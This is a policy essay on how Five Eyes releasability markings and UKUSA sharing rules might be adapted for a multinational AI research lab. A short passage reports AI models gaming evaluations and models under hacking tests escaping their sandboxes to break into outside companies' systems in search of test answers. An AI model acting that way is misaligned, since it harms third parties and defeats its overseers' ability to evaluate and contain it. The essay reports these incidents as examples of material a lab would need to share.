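# Five Eyes releasability markings as a model for sharing findings inside a joint AI lab

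## What is a releasability marking, and what would a joint AI lab have to share?

A releasability marking is a label on a document, or on a single paragraph of one, that lists the foreign partners allowed to receive it. The best-known users are the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In recent years, researchers have proposed that groups of states build advanced AI in a jointly run laboratory. Such a lab would produce trained models, research results and warnings about its own failures, and its members would have to decide which of them may receive each item.

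### The Five Eyes

The partnership deals mainly in signals intelligence, which is what an agency learns by intercepting communications, such as phone calls and emails, and other electronic emissions, such as radar pulses. It began in the Second World War. According to the *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a collection of declassified papers from the US National Security Agency, the American army and navy each built their own ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 5 March 1946, Britain and the United States renewed that cooperation in an agreement then called BRUSA and now called UKUSA. Officials spent the next ten years drafting and revising its appendices, some of which deal with the other three countries. The collection also includes three sets of "security and dissemination regulations" from January and February 1946, so the partners had rules about who may see what weeks before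 they signed the agreement.

### Three questions that secrecy rules answer

An official handling a classified paper has to check three separate things, though people outside government tend to think of secrecy as a single scale, from public to very secret.

One part of a document's marking, the classification level, indicates how much harm a leak would do. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, for information whose disclosure could damage national security; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. The level determines how strong the safe must be and how thoroughly the government vets the people who open it.

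Another question is whether a particular person may read the paper. That person needs a clearance, which a government grants after a background check, and a need to know, meaning that the job requires the paper. A general with a Top Secret clearance may not browse the Top Secret files of a submarine programme he does not work on.

Releasability refers to which countries may receive a document. The classification level doesn't determine this. A Top Secret intercept about a common enemy may go to four allies, while a memo on how to negotiate with one of those allies is not shared with any of them, even if it is only Confidential.

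An American intelligence report carries the answers in a line at the top and bottom of each page. Here is an invented one, in the usual form:

TOP SECRET//SI//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR

TOP SECRET is the classification level, and the double slash separates categories of marking. SI stands for "special intelligence", the American control system for material that comes from intercepted communications. Readers need separate approval for it on top of their clearance, whatever their nationality. REL TO means "releasable to", and the country codes after it form the release list. The United States comes first by convention, followed by Australia and the United Kingdom in alphabetical order of their codes. Canada and New Zealand are not on the list, so a Canadian analyst is not allowed to read this report, even with Canada's highest clearance and a British colleague working on the same problem.

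### Two kinds of joint AI lab

A joint AI lab is an organisation in which several states pool money, computing power and researchers to develop advanced AI models. The main argument for pooling is cost, because training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips running for months, and the bill has grown with each generation. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so any group of states would have to agree on custody of the weights first.

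Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes the scheme closest in membership to the Five Eyes, a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The allies he has in mind include the UK, Canada and Australia, some European NATO members such as France and the Netherlands, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He considers several ways of running it (consensus, one vote per state, votes weighted by contribution) and finds that all of them risk either gridlock or an outvoted United States. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions. Allies would be told of them, could give their views, and could leave the partnership. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would guard them.

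Belfield offers two options for the weights. In the first, the lab keeps them, and users in member countries query the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software use a model without holding a copy. In the second, the lab transfers the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which could then adapt the model and serve their own users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. As with the fuel, somebody would have to monitor the recipients, in this case to stop them from copying the model or retraining it in ways that add dangerous capabilities.

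He gives no rule for who sees the research, but two passing remarks come close to one. He writes that members would have to tell each other when a large training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which datasets it will use. He also suggests that the lab could show an adversary redacted risk assessments and test results to reassure it that nothing threatening is under way. This amounts to a releasability decision, because the lab would have to prepare one version of a finding for insiders and another for everyone else.

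Belfield cites the Five Eyes as evidence that allies can satisfy Washington about their security. He draws on the trust between the partners but does not discuss paperwork such as releasability markings. He comes closest to graded access in an analogy with the F-35 fighter programme, where a partner's tier reflected how much it paid and determined how much technology it received. Yet his account of the Manhattan Project gives allies a reason to want something firmer than consultation. In his account, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, had no part in the decisions, and were shut out from the bomb after the war.

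The other kind of lab leaves the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses what it calls "AI bridge powers": countries with researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough of any of these to keep up alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The paper projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it about $20.6 billion. It proposes a partnership with fewer core facilities than member states.

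Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide what to do with the models, which they might license, run centrally for everyone, release openly, or handle through a mix of these. They assume licensing for illustration and do not address where the weights would be physically stored. They say a little more about research than Belfield does. Findings "could be regularly shared among members", and the founding agreement should cover industrial secrets that the members develop together, because leading AI labs rely on trade secrets far more than on patents. But they also foresee different grades of participation, from founding member to research partner, with national security risks in mind, and they suggest that licensing rights and access could grow with a member's contribution. Graded membership would complicate regular sharing, because somebody would have to decide for each finding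 whether a research partner is on the list of recipients, and the memo has no procedure for that.

A companion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, implicitly goes a step further on the weights. Countries would share the heavy cost of training, then each deploy the model independently for its own citizens and industries. To do that, a country would probably need a copy of the weights, or at least a data centre under its own control that runs them.

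In August 2026 Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey made the case again in *Access is Not Safety*, this time for Sweden. Hatz had worked on the earlier memo, and that summer Washington had cut off Europeans' access to an American model and then restored it. The partnership they propose would guarantee members access to its own models and influence over how the lab trains and controls them. They do not say who would hold the weights or who would read the research. They do emphasise distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same training run. In the common versions of this technique, each site keeps a working copy of the model during training. If the lab used one of these versions, its engineers could place the weights in several countries before diplomats had agreed to it.

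None of these writers proposes borrowing the Five Eyes markings. Applying them to an AI lab is an extrapolation, and it has to be judged on how well the markings fit the material.

### The first lab to be launched

Belfield's US-led partnership remains a proposal, but a European lab has got further. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release. EFAI is planned as a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private founding partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The lab's legal body, a type of consortium that EU law provides for joint digital projects, still needs approval, which the Commission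 has promised to speed up. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the lab is due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The plan may already have been delayed once. In January, Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported on what looks like the same project, driven by France, Germany and the Commission and due to launch in late March.

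By early December 2026, such a lab had been announced and funded but had not started work. It is also small for the job that Abecassis and colleagues describe. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million chip-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously, which is less than half of the 24,000 in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer.

EFAI's founders have committed it to open science. A lab that published everything would not need release lists, but few labs could do that. Even an open lab would hesitate to publish a test result showing that a model can help an attacker break into a power grid.

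### What the lab would hold

Going by these proposals, the members of a joint lab would have at least six kinds of material to divide or share.

- Weights. An example is the copy of a finished model that a licensed Dutch company would receive under Belfield's second route. It could run the model from then on without asking anyone.
- Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train or run models better. Suppose a team finds that a different training schedule gives an equally good model for half the computing power. The whole discovery may fit in a sentence, and a visiting researcher can carry it home in her head.
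- Training data. One member's doctors might write and annotate several thousand medical questions. Abecassis and colleagues point out that expert-labelled data of this sort is the most expensive and the hardest to get, and that it usually has a private owner. Much of it would therefore reach the lab with somebody else's conditions attached.
- Capability test results, such as a report that a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. As Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note, the same skill lets defenders find their own flaws first, so every member has a good reason to ask for the report. Sometimes the result is that the test did not work. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much that it could not reliably measure what the model was able to do.
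- Safety and incident findings. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to their own test. Anthropic went back through its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had got out of supposedly sealed environments and into other organisations' systems. Any lab running similar tests would want to read such a report at once. The report would also tell a thief which door had been open.
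- Security arrangements. Belfield describes what strict protection looks like at government sites: windowless secure rooms, a ban on personal devices, intrusive vetting, and permission slips for travel to conferences abroad. A plain example is the plan of the building where the weights sit, with a list of the people who may enter. Members who entrust their secrets to the lab will want proof that the protection is good, and each extra copy of the proof weakens it a little.

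Intelligence officials developed their markings for reports. Of the six kinds of material a joint lab would have to share, test results and incident findings look most like reports. Weights are more like a machine, in that whoever has them can use them, and an algorithmic insight may never be written down. The members might also choose different recipients for each kind. For example, everyone might get the incident report, four members the test scores, and only one the weights. These differences raise the question of whether one set of markings could govern all six.

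## What did the UKUSA agreement require members to share?

The UKUSA agreement made sharing the default. Britain and the United States agreed to send each other everything their interceptors and codebreakers produced, and a partner that wanted to withhold something had to take a deliberate step.

The London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB) oversaw the arrangement for Britain, and the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB) oversaw it for the American departments concerned. Under these boards, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) did the daily work in Britain and, from 1952, the National Security Agency (NSA) did it in the United States. The agreement covered only communications intelligence (COMINT), the part of signals intelligence that comes from messages.

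### The agreement of 1946 and the revision of 1955 and 1956

Both governments kept the agreement of March 1946 secret for decades. GCHQ did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The British copy has been open to readers at The National Archives since 25 June 2010, under the title *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946).

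A fuller set of papers, LSIB's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), comes from a revision ten years later. It opens with a note from May 1955, which is probably why people speak of "the 1955 agreement", but much of the rest is a draft from 1956. A cover letter of 10 October 1956 describes the main text and its policy appendices as "now informally agreed" between representatives of the NSA and GCHQ. The NSA still had to reconsider them and submit them to the American board, which would then propose them formally to London. Both boards had already dealt with an appendix on Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1955.

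The draft is still a fair guide to what the partners signed in 1946. According to the cover letter, the two agencies preferred amending the old agreement to negotiating a new one, and they kept the changes to a minimum. They reworded the opening so that it bound the two countries as a whole. They also inserted a paragraph on the status of the appendices, which moved later paragraphs down by one, so the 1946 rule in paragraph 3(b) became paragraph 4(b). In 1985 an NSA reviewer wrote that the basic agreement had not changed except for a few proper nouns.

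*Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes the lawsuit that made that review public. The campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued for records of the Five Eyes and obtained reviews, directives and briefing papers from later decades. The full terms now in force are still secret.

### Everything, without a request

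The main text lists six kinds of work whose products the two sides exchange: collecting intercepted traffic, acquiring foreign communications documents and equipment, studying message patterns, breaking codes, decrypting and translating messages, and gathering information on how foreign networks operate.

Appendix C requires each party to make its material available to the other "continuously, currently, and without request". This includes all raw traffic (messages as the interceptors took them down), all finished intelligence, and all technical material, such as data on cipher systems and collection equipment. Each party must also tell the other about its activities, priorities and facilities, "both present and planned".

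The words "without request" matter most, because a partner can't ask for something it has never heard of. Suppose GCHQ intercepted a telegram in a cipher it couldn't read. It would send the raw telegram to Washington, since the NSA might be able to decrypt it. If the NSA broke the cipher, it would send back the decrypted text and, unless it invoked an exception, an account of the method.

This default dates from the start of the agreement. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices*, which sets the 1946 and 1948 texts side by side, has the phrase "without request" in both columns. The 1948 text adds an explicit reference to the exceptions. Under the appendices in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence* (1946), dated a week before the signing, each side was to report which cipher systems it was attacking, roughly how many people worked on each phase and how far they had got, so a partner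 could follow unfinished work as well as results.

Under the same appendices, neither side had to invoke an exception to withhold the source of its raw traffic or how it had collected it. GCHQ could hand over a telegram without saying which cable or embassy it came from. Sharing a technique also didn't override private rights, so an agency might owe royalties on a patented device that its partner could use for free.

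The drafters also expected the volume to become a burden. A 1946 clause allowed the two sides to change the exchange if it took up too many of their staff.

### Two ways to hold something back

The exceptions differ for products (intercepts, decrypted messages and reports) and methods (the techniques that yield them). This distinction goes back at least to 1945. *Outline of British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement*, a draft from that year by ANCIB, the American board's predecessor, has a separate heading for each.

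Under paragraph 4(b), the parties exchange products without restriction unless one asks to exclude something and the other agrees. The British, for example, could not decide alone that their intercepts from a certain country were too delicate to share with Washington. They had to name the subject and get American agreement, and until then they had to share the material like any other.

For methods, paragraph 5(b) lets either party decide on its own to withhold information when its "special interests" call for it, as long as it notifies the other. The notice must include a description of the withheld information that is "sufficient in the opinion of the withholding party, to convey its significance".

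Methods probably received the looser rule because sharing a method gives away more than sharing any single product. The technique that decrypts one foreign telegram can be used on thousands of others, and it may also show a partner how to attack the withholding country's own ciphers. Neither government was likely to let an ally veto its decision to withhold such a technique.

The duty to notify is still quite useful to a partner that doesn't receive the information, because the partner knows that something is missing and roughly how much. It can then start its own research, offer something in exchange for the information, or treat its own estimate of what is possible with more caution. Without a notice, an analyst in London who saw nothing from Washington on a cipher would naturally conclude that Washington had made no progress, and might spend two years repeating finished work.

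One weakness of this protection is that the withholding side judges whether its own description is good enough. "Special interests" can also be read broadly, and neither clause provides for an arbiter. Both sides promised to keep exceptions to "the absolute minimum", but an agency could enforce that promise only by threatening to withhold its own material or to end the agreement, which either party could do at any time by giving notice.

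Applying paragraph 5(b) to a joint AI lab would be an extrapolation, and it would raise a problem that codebreakers faced less often. An algorithmic insight may be so short that describing it well enough to show why it matters gives most of it away.

### Who belonged to which circle

Only Britain and the United States were parties to the agreement. The other three countries of today's Five Eyes were not, but the agreement exempted them from its rules for "third parties", its term for everyone else.

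| Circle | What it received | Who approved the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and Britain | Raw traffic, finished intelligence, technical material and methods, apart from agreed exclusions and methods withheld with notice | USCIB for American recipients, LSIB for British ones |
| Canada | COMINT items, if the side that produced them consented; technical material relevant to its tasks | Either board |
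| Australia and New Zealand | The same as Canada, with special terms for a joint centre in Melbourne | LSIB |
| Third parties | Whatever the two boards agreed to give them | Both boards jointly |

The right-hand column comes from paragraph 9 of the draft, under which the approval required depended on where the recipient was, regardless of who had produced the intelligence. The NSA needed London's approval to give its own material to a ministry in Canberra, but only its own board's approval to give it to a ministry in Ottawa.

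Under Appendix J, neither principal would pass the three middle countries COMINT items from the other's agencies without the other's consent, unless the two had agreed otherwise. (The 1961 General Security Agreement between Britain and the United States required the originator's consent much more widely.) The three countries would receive technical material relevant to their own agencies' tasks, and the director of GCHQ or of the NSA decided what was relevant. The agency that had produced the material could then attach any restrictions it liked. Appendix J did not promise the three countries material "without request". Somebody had to find a reason to send an item to Canada, whereas the principals had to justify withholding one from each other.

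As a condition of membership in this circle, all three countries had given formal assurances that they would follow the rules on third parties, security and commercial use. Britain had made its cooperation depend on "unequivocal" acceptance of a common book of handling instructions.

Canada had a somewhat closer relationship with the United States than Australia and New Zealand did. NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953) is a security appendix that the American board shared with its Canadian counterpart, so Canada had its own bilateral terms. The Americans were to make arrangements with Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with its approval.

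According to the NSA, the agreement came to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The 1956 date marks a formality at most, because Appendix J already listed London's arrangements with all three countries in 1955.

The two principals wrote these terms themselves. USCIB's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) shows that the new appendix grew out of a three-sided conference in Melbourne in September 1953, after which the directors of the NSA and GCHQ settled the draft by letter. London approved it and sent it to Washington in April 1955. London's memo also proposed bringing in other authorities, whose names the censors blacked out, once the two boards had agreed. Those authorities would deal with only one annexure, and the boards would tell them what the rest contained. If they were the Australian and New Zealand authorities, as the context suggests,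 those two countries learned the terms of their own access after others had set them.

The last step in Washington was for members to approve the reply to London. USCIB's follow-up memo from June, *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), told them that the reply would count as approved unless somebody objected by the close of business on Monday 20 June. The reply said the Americans would continue to regard the London board as the authority on COMINT policy in Australia and New Zealand.

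Even the leaders of these countries could know little about the network. David Lange, prime minister of New Zealand when the United States reduced the country's access to intelligence in the 1980s, later wrote that he had learned about the network from a journalist's book. Kim and Perlin quote him as calling it "an outrage" that he and other ministers were told so little.

### Outsiders and businesses

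A principal that wanted to work with a third party first needed the other principal's consent. It could then proceed as it saw fit, without disclosing its channels, but it had to share the results with the other principal. Neither could reveal the UKUSA agreement's existence to a third party unless both consented.

Third parties sometimes had something to offer in return, such as a listening post in a useful place. The factors that the boards had to weigh are listed in guidance NSA has released on sorting COMINT into security categories. They included the risk that a third party would exploit the material in ways that London and Washington couldn't control, and the value of helping it so that it would keep supplying intercepts that nobody else could provide. According to the guidance, a class of COMINT "once downgraded, may not effectively be upgraded", since a board that had loosened the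 rules for a type of material could not recover the copies already shared.

Allied military commands did not fit neatly into any circle. A March 1953 conference report released by NSA refers to separate papers on COMINT for NATO's headquarters in Europe and its Atlantic command. One dealt with intelligence "beyond the scope of third party collaboration" and was referred for further talks among the Americans, British and Canadians.

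Britain and the United States competed for trade, and an intercepted telegram about the terms of an oil concession would have helped a British company against an American one, or the reverse. Paragraph 10 therefore bars the boards from passing COMINT-derived information to anyone, "governmental or otherwise", who will exploit it commercially, unless the other party has received notice and consented in that instance. The security rules of February 1946 were stricter and barred sending the material to any office from which it might reasonably be expected to reach somebody who could profit from it, with no exception for consent.

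A joint AI lab could hardly adopt either version unchanged, because both Belfield's partnership and the European Future AI Initiative include companies. A ban on commercial use would exclude some of the research's funders.

### The joint centre in Melbourne

Most of the agreement concerns exchange between separate national agencies, but Annexure J1, which accompanied Appendix J in 1955, concerns the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne, a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with an integrated staff. The annexure contrasts the Branch with Canada's purely national centre in Ottawa.

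It was a civilian organisation under the Australian Department of Defence, but Australia did not control it alone. The Australian and New Zealand authorities agreed its tasks with the London board, and GCHQ controlled only technical matters, on the board's behalf.

The United States was not a member and dealt with the Melbourne centre task by task. GCHQ told the NSA what the centre was working on and gave advance notice of any new or altered task. The NSA then decided which tasks fell within the field of collaboration. The NSA and the centre exchanged raw material, technical material and finished intelligence directly on those tasks. The NSA would also supply material on other tasks it judged relevant to the centre's work. The NSA and GCHQ kept a current list of the tasks in both categories.

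Sorting material by task suited a mixed staff because everyone assigned to an approved task could see the material for it, regardless of nationality. If the NSA had instead wanted to send a report to the Australians in the building but not to the New Zealanders, the restriction would have been awkward to apply and easy to break, since both worked on the same intercepts. The drawback of sorting by task was that the NSA had to be willing to share with all three nationalities before it opened a task. A jointly staffed AI lab would also have to choose between sorting by country and sorting by project.

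The exchange on the chosen tasks was to be "complete in scope", but either agency could withhold material in special circumstances "at its discretion". Unlike paragraph 5(b), this clause does not require an agency to notify the other or describe what it is withholding. GCHQ could expect to be told when the NSA was withholding a method. Melbourne's terms gave it no such assurance, even though the NSA received advance notice of Melbourne's whole programme of work.

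The agencies kept revising these terms. In the 1956 draft, the NSA and GCHQ were to set the technical procedures for exchanges between the NSA and Melbourne. The NSA has released a later Annexure J1, dated 13 February 1961.

### Visitors and borrowed staff

Under Appendix I, each principal also kept a senior liaison officer in the other's country, and all official communication passed through that officer. Liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced COMINT, except those containing "unexchangeable" information. The host also decided whom a liaison officer could approach with questions.

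The appendix also provided for specialists on loan, who proved harder to control. By 1985 the two agencies had analysts in each other's headquarters, and GCHQ had direct access to NSA computers. In an undated assessment that Kim and Perlin discuss, an NSA liaison officer complained that some of these "integrees", employees of one agency who work under the direction of the other, had begun to act as GCHQ representatives. The officer also complained that a few had become special assistants in offices with sensitive missions, where they lobbied for GCHQ.

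GCHQ had recently pressed for a particular post, and the NSA refused because it would have let GCHQ see operations that the two did not share. The NSA could apply the limit because somebody noticed what the post would reveal. An integree works as a colleague, unlike a liaison officer, who has to be kept out of certain rooms, and each change of job may give the integree access to new material.

### From exceptions to markings

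The arrangement depended on both sides knowing what they had excluded, but they kept loose records from early on. In 1956 the NSA and GCHQ agreed not to "over-formalise" their technical understandings and to keep settling them by direct signals and letters. The 1985 review found that the two agencies divided a significant amount of work through personal contact, without any formal document.

In 1993 the NSA's operations staff tried to write down what the agency exchanged with Britain. They reported that no single document set it out in enough detail, and that a list of everything shared would take far too many hours to compile. They proposed to list what the NSA did not share instead, and asked managers to answer to the best of their knowledge. Under a default of sharing, the list of exceptions should be short. But if the agency had obtained consent for every excluded product and sent a notice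 for every withheld method, it should have had most of that list already. The request suggests that the NSA had withheld some things without the consent or notice that the agreement required.

A 1997 briefing paper for President Clinton still described exchange with Britain as unrestricted except in areas that either side had specifically excluded, and gave "U.S. ONLY information" as an example. A 2012 directive on all four partners seems narrower. They receive raw traffic, technical material and reports from the American effort "on mutual targets", along with intelligence that concerns their own political, economic, military or security interests.

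Computers made informal exceptions harder to maintain, because a partner's analyst can search a database without asking anyone for a file. Under an NSA directive revised in September 2015, a database open to a partner country's staff should contain only classified information marked as releasable to that country. If it contains other classified information, the system must be able to hide that information from them.

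## How do NOFORN, REL TO and the related markings work?

NOFORN, REL TO and the related markings are American. Each one records a decision by the US government about its own information, or about information that another government has entrusted to it. The UKUSA agreement settled what the partners owed each other, but it didn't create the markings. American officials use them to tell their colleagues who may receive each paragraph of a document.

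### Who runs the system

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the markings. Under *ICD 710* (2013), a directive from the DNI's office (ODNI), a central register lists every marking the agencies may use.

Partners have no vote on the sharing decision behind a marking. Under ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the main directive on sharing, such decisions are "inherently U.S. governmental functions", and only government officials may make them. In 1946 the United States promised to get Britain's agreement before excluding a product from the exchange, but an American analyst doesn't need any foreign agreement to mark a paragraph NOFORN. The promise may still bind the government, but the marking doesn't show whether the government kept it.

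The sharing directive dates from March 2013 and became public only through a freedom-of-information request. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the policy it replaced was not known to have ever become public.

The fullest public guide to the markings is ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), which took effect on December 31, 2016 and was released in 2021. ODNI is supposed to revise it at least annually, so newer internal editions almost certainly exist, but none seems to be public. Other public sources give some indication of how far the 2016 rules still hold. ODNI's *Information Security Marking Metadata*, a standard that lets computers read the markings, has a public version from November 2022. The dated list in FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* shows no replacement for the 2013 directive or the guidance under it, and the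 Department of Defense's *Controlled Unclassified Information Markings* (2024) still covers REL TO. In April 2026, however, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carried a notice that all such policies were under review.

### Four markings for foreign partners

The markings rest on a distinction between disclosure and release. An official discloses intelligence to foreign recipients by showing or describing it without leaving a copy, and releases it by giving them a copy to keep. ODNI's March 2014 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, defines four markings in these terms.

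NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", means that no foreign government, international organisation or coalition partner may receive the information in any form, including in conversation. The agency that produced the information can consent to an exception. NOFORN is the strictest of the four markings, and an official can't combine it with the other three.

REL TO permits release to the countries it names, and the information is NOFORN for everyone else. The originator has already approved this release, so an American officer who holds the report may give it to a listed partner without asking again, unless the report is also marked ORCON. That marking keeps further distribution under the originator's control.

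RELIDO stands for "releasable by information disclosure official". The originator uses this marking to leave the release decision to a senior disclosure authority, an official each agency appoints for the purpose. Suppose a CIA analyst writes a paragraph on how a militia gets its fuel and can't foresee which partners will need it. If she marks it RELIDO, the Defense Intelligence Agency's disclosure authority could give it to Kenya months later without consulting her. She could also combine RELIDO with REL TO, naming Australia now and leaving decisions about other countries to the disclosure authorities. ODNI strongly encourages using RELIDO because it speeds up decisions.

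DISPLAY ONLY permits disclosure, but not release, to the countries it names, so the material has to stay under American control. The examples in ODNI's manual mostly involve Iraq and Afghanistan. An American officer could let an Iraqi colonel study a map on a laptop but would have to keep the laptop, so the colonel would leave with only what he remembered.

### When a paragraph has no release marking

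An agency must put one of these markings on every classified paragraph of a finished analytic report, but internal papers and other intelligence may lack them. If a marking is missing and nobody knows the terms on which the originator supplied the information, officials follow a default rule in ODNI's manual. They treat classified information from before 28 June 2010 as NOFORN. They do the same with information from that date or later if it carries another restriction on distribution, not counting the SI marking for intercepted communications. Otherwise they treat the newer information as RELIDO, so an officer should ask a disclosure authority about sharing it.

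In practice, people may restrict sharing more than the rules require. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, argues that the American system puts security ahead of sharing and that its complicated procedures often lead people to use NOFORN by default. This seems plausible, because an analyst can type NOFORN in a second, whereas a REL TO list requires a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

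### Country codes and group codes

A REL TO list can include group codes after the country codes, most of them four letters long. FVEY stands for all the Five Eyes countries, and ACGU for Australia, Canada, Great Britain and the United States, which leaves out New Zealand. NATO has its own code. "REL TO USA" with nothing after it isn't a valid marking, because it wouldn't release the information to anyone else.

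The codes must follow a fixed order and spelling because computers sort documents by them. After a change to the manual, agencies have a year to adapt their systems, which must then reject documents with the wrong markings unless ODNI grants a waiver. The NSA had a waiver for EYES ONLY, an older marking that named the Five Eyes partners that could read a signals intelligence report. The waiver was due to expire on 1 October 2017, and anyone who reused a paragraph from an EYES ONLY report had to change the marking to REL TO.

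Officials mark each paragraph, title, table and bullet point separately, in brackets at its start, so that they can share the harmless parts of a sensitive report. This works less well for material without paragraphs, and when ODNI issued the manual, the agencies had a temporary exemption for complex diagrams, equations, simulations and raw data. Nobody may quote a document exempted this way in a new classified report, because a reader can't tell which marking applies to which part.

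### Information that belongs to somebody else

American reports often include material from partners. The FGI marking, for "foreign government information", shows that another government has a say in what happens to that material. It covers information that a foreign government supplied in confidence and information that the United States produced under a joint arrangement requiring confidence. A British paragraph in an American report might begin (//GBR S//REL TO USA, GBR), where the S shows that Britain classified it as Secret.

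If the source country allows further sharing, the American official who reuses the material adds a REL TO list. If the source country forbids sharing, or if the material arrived without a release marking and nobody has approved its release, the official marks it NOFORN. Where an agreement requires it, the source government must consent before a third country can receive the material.

A REL TO marking can even keep a country from getting back information it supplied. If the list on a paragraph of German information leaves out Germany, the holder can't send the paragraph back there without approval. ODNI's manual has a sample paragraph of German Secret information that officials may not return to Germany. The restriction probably exists because the returned paragraph would show what the Americans had done with the information.

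If the source country must stay hidden, the official writes FGI without a country code. If even the foreign origin is secret, the official marks the paragraph as though it were American. Readers then can't tell that another government must consent to its release, so the protection depends on the few people who know where it came from.

The JOINT marking is for information that the United States and at least one other country or international organisation own or produced together. No other country uses it. A British-American paper would carry this line:

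//JOINT SECRET GBR USA//REL TO USA, GBR

The double slash at the start shows that the classification isn't purely American. Every co-owner has to be on the release list, so a JOINT paper can't be NOFORN. Nobody else may receive it until the co-owners approve. If Britain and the United States agreed to share the paper with the other three Five Eyes partners, the list would change to "REL TO USA, FVEY", but the two countries would remain the paper's only owners. An American analyst also needs approval from all the co-owners before quoting the paper in a US report.

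JOINT is the American marking that comes closest to fitting what a joint AI lab would produce, though ODNI designed it for intelligence and applying it to a lab would be an extrapolation. It would let each co-owner veto release to anyone else. For example, if the seven countries and the European Commission behind the European Future AI Initiative co-owned a test result under JOINT, any one of them could block its release to a ninth party.

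### The test for release

An official who wants to release American intelligence has to show that the United States will gain from it. This is nearly the reverse of the UKUSA default, under which the partners exchanged material "without request". ODNI's directive supports sharing that is lawful and clearly in the national interest. The sharing should also have a specific purpose and usually a limited duration.

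ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* sets out the detailed rules. A release must fit American foreign policy and bring an identifiable benefit, such as serving a diplomatic or military purpose, supporting an alliance, or helping an American intelligence operation. The benefit can also be something of similar value received in return, so an official can justify a trade.

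The recipient must also be likely to protect the information. It must be expected to get the originator's approval before passing the intelligence on or using it for a new purpose, and to be able and willing to guard it about as well as the Americans do. To judge this, officials can draw on a counterintelligence assessment or the US embassy's view. The directive allows an exception for a recipient with poor safeguards if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak.

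Finally, the recipient must be unlikely to use the intelligence unlawfully or against American interests. If a release would help someone carry out a lethal operation, the request goes to the National Security Council.

Regardless of the benefit, officials may not release intelligence if a law or treaty forbids it, material from another government without that government's consent, or non-public information about Americans unless specific legal rules allow it.

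Other cases usually need the DNI's approval, including sharing intelligence about the recipient itself. For example, the CIA would usually need approval to give New Zealand a report on a quarrel inside New Zealand's cabinet, however well New Zealand protects secrets. The same applies to reports that would identify a source or expose the most sensitive details of a collection system.

The directive has gaps that would matter to a joint lab. It doesn't cover military information or nuclear weapons data, which have separate rules. It covers release to governments, coalitions and international organisations. A foreign contractor with no tie to a state doesn't qualify unless the DNI decides otherwise, so a lab's private partners would need their own rule.

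### Asking, refusing and appealing

An agency can have a standing arrangement with a partner, often a memorandum that lists the topics and classification levels the agency will share. Releases within such an arrangement generally need no further approval, according to ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination*. Most material presumably reaches the Five Eyes partners this way.

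Adding a new topic or a new recipient country to an arrangement counts as a "significant expansion", which needs the DNI's approval after talks with the CIA and a foreign-policy review at the State Department. For smaller changes, the head of the agency gives the others five business days' notice and can go ahead if nobody objects.

Outside these arrangements, officials decide case by case. An American organisation that wants to share another agency's report with a partner asks that agency for permission. Under ODNI's directive, the agency should generally answer a routine request within seven working days, or explain the delay and say when it expects to decide. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing. The requester can then propose other wording, and the agency must help look for a version both can accept.

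If the two agencies still disagree, the dispute goes to the agency heads and then to the DNI, whose decision is final. The DNI can settle it because every agency involved answers to the same government. The members of a joint lab would have no common superior unless their founding agreement created one.

The partner has no formal role in this process. New Zealand can ask a friendly American officer for help, but an American organisation has to file the request and the appeal. The directive also doesn't require anyone to tell New Zealand about a refusal. Britain had somewhat more under UKUSA, which required a side that withheld a method to notify the other.

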